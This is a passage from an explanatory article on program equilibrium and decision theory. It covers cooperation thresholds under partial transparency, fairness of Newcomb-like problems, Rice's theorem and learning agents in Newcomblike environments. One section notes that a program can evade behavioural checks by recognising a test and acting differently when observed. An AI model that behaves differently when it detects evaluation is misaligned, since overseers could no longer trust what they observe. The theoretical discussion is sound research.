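| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and programs that insist on certainty need full transparency. Textual signals support cooperation at lower transparency than behavioural signals when the programs are less cautious, but the reverse is true when α is 0.8 or 0.9. At the same transparency level, both kinds of signal remove the same amount of uncertainty, but they may distinguish different pairs of programs.

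The change at each threshold was abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome at t = 0.47. At t = 0.48, full cooperation was also an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. This held at and above every threshold in the table, even though mutual defection remained an equilibrium.

Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges of behavioural transparency, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at α = 0.8. In these ranges, populations never settled but cycled among the counterparts of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and mutual cooperation averaged about 20%. Slightly more transparency brought back complete defection, so cooperation didn't always rise with transparency. Duclaux and colleagues haven't proved that it should in general. A more precise signal makes deviations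 easier to detect, but it also changes every program's input and may change what the programs do.

The thresholds apply only to these eight programs. They also assume that no program can prove, within its search limit, that another search of the same length has failed. If programs can prove this, populations still reach full cooperation at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. For the more cautious programs, cooperation is then also possible in some ranges of low transparency, separated by ranges where full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

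## Should agents be judged by their code or by their actual behaviour?

In the populations that Duclaux and colleagues studied, programs sometimes cooperated more easily when they had signals about each other's text, and sometimes when they had signals about each other's behaviour. Anyone who writes a conditional program has to choose whether it responds to text or behaviour. Philosophers who use predictors to compare decision theories face a similar choice. They have to decide which problems are fair tests, because it is easy to invent one that rewards an agent for almost anything, including bad design.

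### Choices, policies and algorithms

If someone offers an agent $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y, her payment depends only on what she chooses, not on why she chooses it or what she would have done if the offer had been different.

Other problems pay for the agent's whole policy, including parts of it that she never carries out. In a problem called counterfactual mugging, an honest predictor who has the agent's source code tosses a coin. In the version in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, the predictor asks her for $1 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10, but only if she would have paid after tails. A policy of paying earns an average of

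0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50,

and a policy of refusing earns nothing. After heads, nobody asks the agent to do anything. Two agents can therefore have the same actual behaviour and still receive different amounts, because they would have acted differently after tails.

A problem can also reward agents for the algorithm they use. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who always picks the option that comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who rewards only agents that follow this rule. If the options are an apple and a pear, an agent who takes the apple because "apple" comes before "pear" gets a prize, while one who takes it because she likes apples gets nothing. The predictor would reward only the first agent even if both would make the same choice in every situation they could face.

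### Why Newcomb's problem counts as fair

Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. A fair problem can pay agents for their choices or policies, but not for reasoning alphabetically. They argue that an agent controls what she does but may not control which decision procedure she runs, so a problem that punishes her for the procedure itself shows nothing about how well the procedure makes decisions.

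The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later Lewis, argued that Newcomb's problem is unfair in this way. Causal decision theorists can't help being causal decision theorists, and someone could as easily invent a problem in which their rivals do badly, such as one where a mind reader gives $1,000,000 only to evidential decision theorists. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such problems exist and that no theory can do best in all of them. But they deny that Newcomb's problem is one of them, because its predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever the reason. A causal decision theorist who did so would get the million, and so would the alphabetical agent, since "one box" comes before "two boxes".

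They also think that the complaint about rewarding irrationality begs the question, because the two sides disagree about whether one-boxing is rational. The complaint might explain why a theory that gives bad advice elsewhere happens to succeed in one problem, but it can't be the only argument against a theory.

A causal decision theorist can accept that the problem doesn't discriminate by algorithm and still deny that the agent who ends up richer made the better choice.

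Counting only behaviour *in that problem* also excludes some tests of behaviour. A mind reader who pays people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem is responding to behaviour, but in a different problem. Similarly, PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would cooperate with DefectBot. One could reply that a program's policy covers all its possible opponents, so its treatment of DefectBot is part of what the players submitted. The informal definition doesn't specify where one problem ends and another begins.

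### A problem aimed at one theory

A simpler definition, which calls a problem fair whenever agents who make the same choice get the same payoff, also counts problems designed to defeat one theory as fair. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* gives an example based on an idea by the LessWrong user drnickbone. An agent may take one of two boxes. A predictor works out which box a theory, T, would choose and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is also shiny, which makes the box itself worth $10 to the agent.

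An agent who follows T knows that she will miss the $1,000 whichever box she takes, so she takes the shiny one and gets $10. Anyone else can work out that she will do this, take the plain box and get $1,000. The payoff depends only on which box an agent takes, but the problem is clearly rigged against T.

The same trick works against any theory, so none can do best in every problem that is fair in this sense. A program that always takes the plain box also gets $1,000 without any computation, so a defender of T can't object that its rivals win only by running for longer to work out what T would do and therefore where the money is.

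A natural repair is to make the predictor target whoever is choosing, so that it puts the $1,000 in the box that agent won't take and nobody can get more than $10. However, Yudkowsky and Soares know of no principled way to turn every problem that is unfair to one decision theory into a corresponding problem for another.

*Asymptotic Decision Theory* proposes a definition of fairness based on regret. A problem is "regret-free" if the agent wouldn't have done better by optimising for some other, imaginary world. The original problem isn't regret-free for someone who follows T, because a false belief about which box was shiny could have led her to the money. If the predictor targets whoever is choosing, a false belief doesn't help, because the predictor foresees its effect too. But the definition refers to one kind of agent, and in some regret-free problems another theory always does worse than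 that agent. If every agent had its own version of the definition, simple agents could dismiss ordinary games as unfair to them.

### Slepnev's three formal classes

Vladimir Slepnev defined three classes of fair problem for updateless decision theory and considers them essentially equivalent. The first appears in cousin_it (2014), *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT*. It consists of games, drawn as trees, that one player plays against chance. At each branching point, either chance or the player decides what happens next. If she can't tell two points apart, she must use the same rule at both, though she may randomise separately at each.

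In counterfactual mugging, for example, the tree begins with the coin toss. Tails leads to the real request for $1, and heads leads to the predictor's simulation of that request. The player can't tell which she is facing, so she pays with the same probability p in both. Her average payoff is 0.5 × $10p − 0.5 × $1p = $4.50p, so she does best by always paying. The tree contains no information about her code, so two players with the same policy must get the same average payoff.

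Slepnev's second class consists of programs with a halting oracle, such as the `world` program for Newcomb's problem. `world` uses the agent only by calling `agent()`, so any other program that returned the same number would get the same payoff.

The third class replaces programs with formulas in provability logic, which describes what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. Here fairness has an exact definition. A problem is provably fair if PA, using only general facts about provability, proves for all agents A and B that

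if A and B choose the same action, they get the same payoff.

In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, agents that make the same choice get the same payoff. But suppose the predictor fills the opaque box only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the agent will take one box. Agent A always takes one box. Agent B takes one box if PA is consistent and both boxes otherwise. Since PA is consistent, both agents take one box. PA can prove this for A but not for B, because a proof for B would also prove that PA is consistent, and PA can't prove its own consistency. A therefore gets $1,000,000 and B gets nothing, although they made the same choice.

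For each provably fair problem, some finite list of true axioms lets a proof-searching updateless agent get the best possible result. The list depends on the problem, so there can still be a rigged problem for every theory. Adding axioms produces a slightly different agent, which the rigged problem no longer targets.

None of the three classes accounts for limits on computing time. Slepnev could not find a similar class for ordinary programs, which take time to run, so a slow predictor may be unable to keep up with them.

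### Is "agent simulates predictor" fair?

This limit matters for Drescher's problem, in which a weak predictor leaves the opaque box empty because it knows that an agent who can simulate it will take both boxes. *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (Chris_Leong, 2018) argued that the agent's algorithm affects the payoff here, because the predictor can only forecast agents whose algorithms are simple enough. An agent who took only the opaque box after a long calculation might find it empty, while a simpler agent who made the same choice would get the million.

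Slepnev agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit. The problem doesn't fit any of his classes, because it depends on what the predictor and the agent believe about calculations they haven't finished. One reader of his 2014 post tried to draw it as a tree by treating an agent who can simulate the predictor as one who can see into both boxes. In that tree, the best policy is usually to take one box whatever the agent sees. Slepnev replied that the diagram hid the uncertainty about calculations instead of explaining it.

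Others defended the problem as fair by imagining a long series of such games, in which the agent and the predictor both know what happened in every earlier game. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it from the record, however complicated the agent's code is, and from then on only the policy matters.

Vanessa Kosoy made a related distinction about Newcomb's problem while discussing *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019) with Abram Demski. If the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, an agent who also learns will come to take only one box, because she discovers that the predictor fills it once she has done so for long enough. She will instead learn to take both boxes if the predictor only analyses her source code.

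Suppose, for example, that the predictor fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. Taking both boxes gains her $1,000 now and costs her $1,000,000 in the next round. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ dollars to her now, taking one box is better when

δ × $1,000,000 > $1,000,

so even an agent who values the next round at only 1% of the present one should take one box.

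Demski objected that this gives no reason to take one box in the last round, or in a problem the agent meets only once. A predictor who could read the agent's code might foresee that she would take both boxes in the last round, and would then leave the box empty whatever she had done before. She would then have no reason to take one box in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round. An agent who predictably took one box would do better. Kosoy replied that an agent who has only just met a predictor must have learned that its first forecast will be right. If she learned this by meeting many similar predictors, the problem is again part of a series.

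Kosoy also once joked about a "predictor" whose whole program is `return DEFECT`, with a comment that it defects only because it knows you will. No policy could change what this program does, so nobody should cooperate in the hope of influencing it. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak to be worth responding to. The two sides therefore differ less in what they think an agent should do than in which predictor they have in mind. A predictor that learns from a long record rewards an agent for its policy, while one that only analyses code may also reward it for being easy to analyse.

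Wei Dai questioned whether the label "fair" was useful. If a decision theory could solve Drescher's problem without doing worse elsewhere, he saw no reason to define a class of fair problems that excluded that problem. If no existing theory did well everywhere, he suggested, an agent could identify the kind of problem it faced and apply the theory that suited it. Leong answered that studying one class of fair problems had led to causal decision theory, and studying another to a forerunner of functional decision theory. Dai's combined agent would also still find the box empty unless even a weak predictor could foresee which theory it would choose.

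### The case for judging by behaviour

Players who submit programs and people who evaluate decision theories have similar reasons to care about behaviour. Two programs that differ only in a line that never runs behave identically towards every opponent, so nobody gains by treating them differently. CliqueBot does treat them differently, so one extra space can prevent cooperation between players who both want it.

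The look of a program's code is also easier to fake than its behaviour. An opponent can pass SimilarBot's test with a near-copy of SimilarBot's code and still defect, but it can pass DupocBot's test only by cooperating in the current match. A player who wants to earn more than 1 against DupocBot therefore has to change what her program does, not just how it is written.

This argument supports judging a program by its behaviour in the current match rather than its behaviour in general. JustBot also judges behaviour, but it looks at how its opponent treats FairBot, so OnlyFairBot can exploit JustBot. However, PrudentBot has to look beyond the current match to tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

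### What behaviour leaves hidden

Judging programs by their behaviour requires knowing how they behave, and no general method can always determine this. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. This is because such an algorithm could be used to decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible in 1936.

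Requiring every player's program to return an answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Take any program M and write:

```
def Sleeper(opponent):
    if stops_within(M, steps=len(opponent)):
        return "D"
    return "C"
```

Sleeper runs M for as many steps as there are characters in the opponent's text, so it always gives an answer. It cooperates with everyone if M never stops, but if M stops after a million steps, it defects against every opponent whose text has at least a million characters. An algorithm that could always determine whether such a program cooperates with everyone could therefore determine whether M ever stops.

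But Rice's theorem doesn't rule out every way of judging programs by their behaviour. We can easily find out what Sleeper does against one particular opponent by running it. An algorithm can also give correct answers about many programs and give up on the rest. DupocBot works this way, since it defects when its search fails.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that it may also not be feasible to work out a randomised agent's exact probabilities from its code, but that anyone who can run the agent can estimate them. With 10,000 independent runs, the estimate will usually be within about one percentage point of the true value.

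Much of the behaviour that matters also can't be observed, because it is a response to situations that never arise. When two CliqueBots meet, an observer sees them cooperate, just as two CooperateBots would. The CliqueBots' cooperation is stable because each would punish a deviation, but neither deviates, so the observer never sees the punishment. Similarly, an agent known to refuse blackmail may never be threatened, and her record then looks the same as that of someone who would pay but has never met a blackmailer.

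Kosoy pointed out that in counterfactual mugging, an agent who learns from experience sees what happens after heads and after tails, but it is unclear how she could learn that her reward after heads depends on what she would have done after tails. If she could commit before the coin toss, she could observe how the predictor responded to different commitments. Demski worried that she might then commit to something foolish before she knew enough. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire after some time, but wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent ought to be able to solve the problem.

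Readable code can make a commitment credible by showing what an agent would do in cases that never arise. Duclaux and colleagues describe programs, company bylaws and government constitutions as transparent commitment devices. In the 0-to-10 game, a predictor would lose nothing by announcing that it will refuse unfair demands, so the human has little reason to believe the announcement. She has more reason to believe it if she can read the predictor's program and the predictor can't replace that program before it runs.

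### Deviations that nobody can detect

A theorem by Duclaux and colleagues gives a condition under which information about a program is useless for this purpose. It applies to games of partial transparency, where programs receive only signals about each other. Suppose a player is considering some program P. She has *undetectable deviations* if, for every signal her program might receive and every action she might want it to take, there is a program that

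- gives the other player the same signal as P, and
- takes that action when it receives that signal.

This must hold for every program P she could submit. If both players have undetectable deviations, then the program equilibria in which neither player randomises over programs produce exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of the base game.

Suppose programs P and Q are in equilibrium and play actions a and b. If player 1 would earn more by playing x against b, she can replace P with a program that gives Q the same signal but plays x. Q still plays b, so player 1 gains, which contradicts the assumption that P and Q were in equilibrium. So a must be a best reply to b, and by the same argument b must be a best reply to a. Conversely, any pure equilibrium of the base game remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always takes her equilibrium action.

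Suppose that four companies each sell a CooperateBot and a DefectBot, and that a program can detect only which company made its opponent. This narrows eight possibilities to two. But a player can always switch from a company's CooperateBot to the same company's DefectBot without the opponent detecting it, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

The signals in this example are as informative as the theorem allows. The theorem requires each group of programs that look alike to contain at least one program for every action, so the number of signals times the number of actions can't exceed the number of programs. With eight programs and two actions, there can be at most four signals. When players can read each other's full code, all eight programs look different and the theorem doesn't apply. Having more than four signals doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the programs must also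 make good use of them.

Duclaux and colleagues compare the theorem to a principle the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1979. Under this principle, an employer who can't watch an employee work can improve the employee's contract with an extra signal only if the signal gives further information about what the employee did.

In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails even if only one player can deviate undetectably. If her program cooperated in equilibrium, she could gain by switching to one that looked the same but defected. Her program must therefore defect, and the other player's best reply is to defect too. In the trust game between Alice and Bobble, trust is possible even if Alice can deviate undetectably, because her best reply to cooperation is to trust Bobble. Only Bobble's deviations need to be visible.

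The theorem partly supports both sides. A program's text helps sustain cooperation only if it reveals something about what the program will do. Observing behaviour doesn't help if the player can change it undetected, as she can when her program recognises a test.

### Learning when others respond to your policy

An agent can also misjudge her own behaviour if she looks only at the results of individual actions. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose makers choose at random each morning whether it will drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same on both kinds of day. Careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to journeys, so it looks better. But once careful cars are common, drivers learn that they can cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer. The experiment missed this effect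 because it tested careful driving only when other drivers didn't know the car was being careful.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) note in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that the usual theory of learning by trial and error without a model of the world assumes that the environment is stable and separate from the agent. Bell and colleagues drop this assumption. In what they call a Newcomblike decision process, the result of an action can depend on the agent's policy, not just on the action and the current situation. They study agents that estimate the reward from each action, try every action from time to time, and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate.

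In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but can't foresee her random draws. If she takes one box with probability p, the opaque box contains 10 units with probability p and is otherwise empty. The other box always contains 5 units.

| Chance that she takes one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
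| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Whatever her policy is, taking both boxes pays 5 more than taking one, so she learns to take both. As she does so more often, the opaque box is full less often, and her average payoff falls towards 5, below the 10 she would have earned by always taking one box.

Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call a policy ratifiable if every action it uses is a best action for someone following that policy. If one of these agents settles on a policy and her estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes. An agent who stopped experimenting could keep taking one box, but only because she would never find out that taking both pays more.

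Kosoy said in the same discussion with Demski that any such learner would come to take one box if she met Newcomb's problem repeatedly. This is compatible with the point above, because Kosoy had in mind a predictor who foresees the action itself. If that predictor is nearly always right, even when the agent experiments, she finds that one box pays far more on average and learns to take it. Bell and colleagues' predictor fills the box with the same probability whether the agent is about to follow her usual choice or experiment. Her experiments therefore show her what happens when she departs from her policy, but not what would happen if she had a different one.

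Sometimes the best policy is ratifiable, but the agent still can't learn it. Suppose Death knows the probabilities with which a man will go to Damascus or Aleppo, and uses the same probabilities to choose where to wait for him. The man's best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time, which gives him an even chance of survival. But if he learns by a common method, almost always taking the action he estimates to be better, he never gives the cities equal probability. When he mostly goes to Damascus, Aleppo becomes safer, and once he switches to Aleppo, Damascus becomes safer, so he never settles on a policy.

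A method that changes its probabilities more gradually can succeed here. Bell and colleagues tested one in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is only half as bad, so the best policy is to go there two thirds of the time. The agent reliably learned this if it reduced its randomness slowly enough. But they also built a three-action problem in which even this method never settles. A ratifiable policy exists, as in every such problem where small changes in policy have only small effects, but learning tends to push the agent away from it.

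Rock-paper-scissors seems to cause similar trouble if a win is worth 1, a loss is worth −10 and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the agent. Always playing rock would be one of the best policies, because every game would be a draw. But an agent that mostly plays rock finds that paper wins, and after it switches to paper, it finds that scissors wins. In simulations by Bell and colleagues, some agents kept switching and stayed with each move for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that these agents never settle even on a fixed long-run frequency for each move.

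Alternatively, an agent could estimate the value of whole policies instead of single actions. In the Newcomb example, it would compare the averages in the last column of the table and learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think this could avoid the problem in principle, but they don't know how practical it would be.
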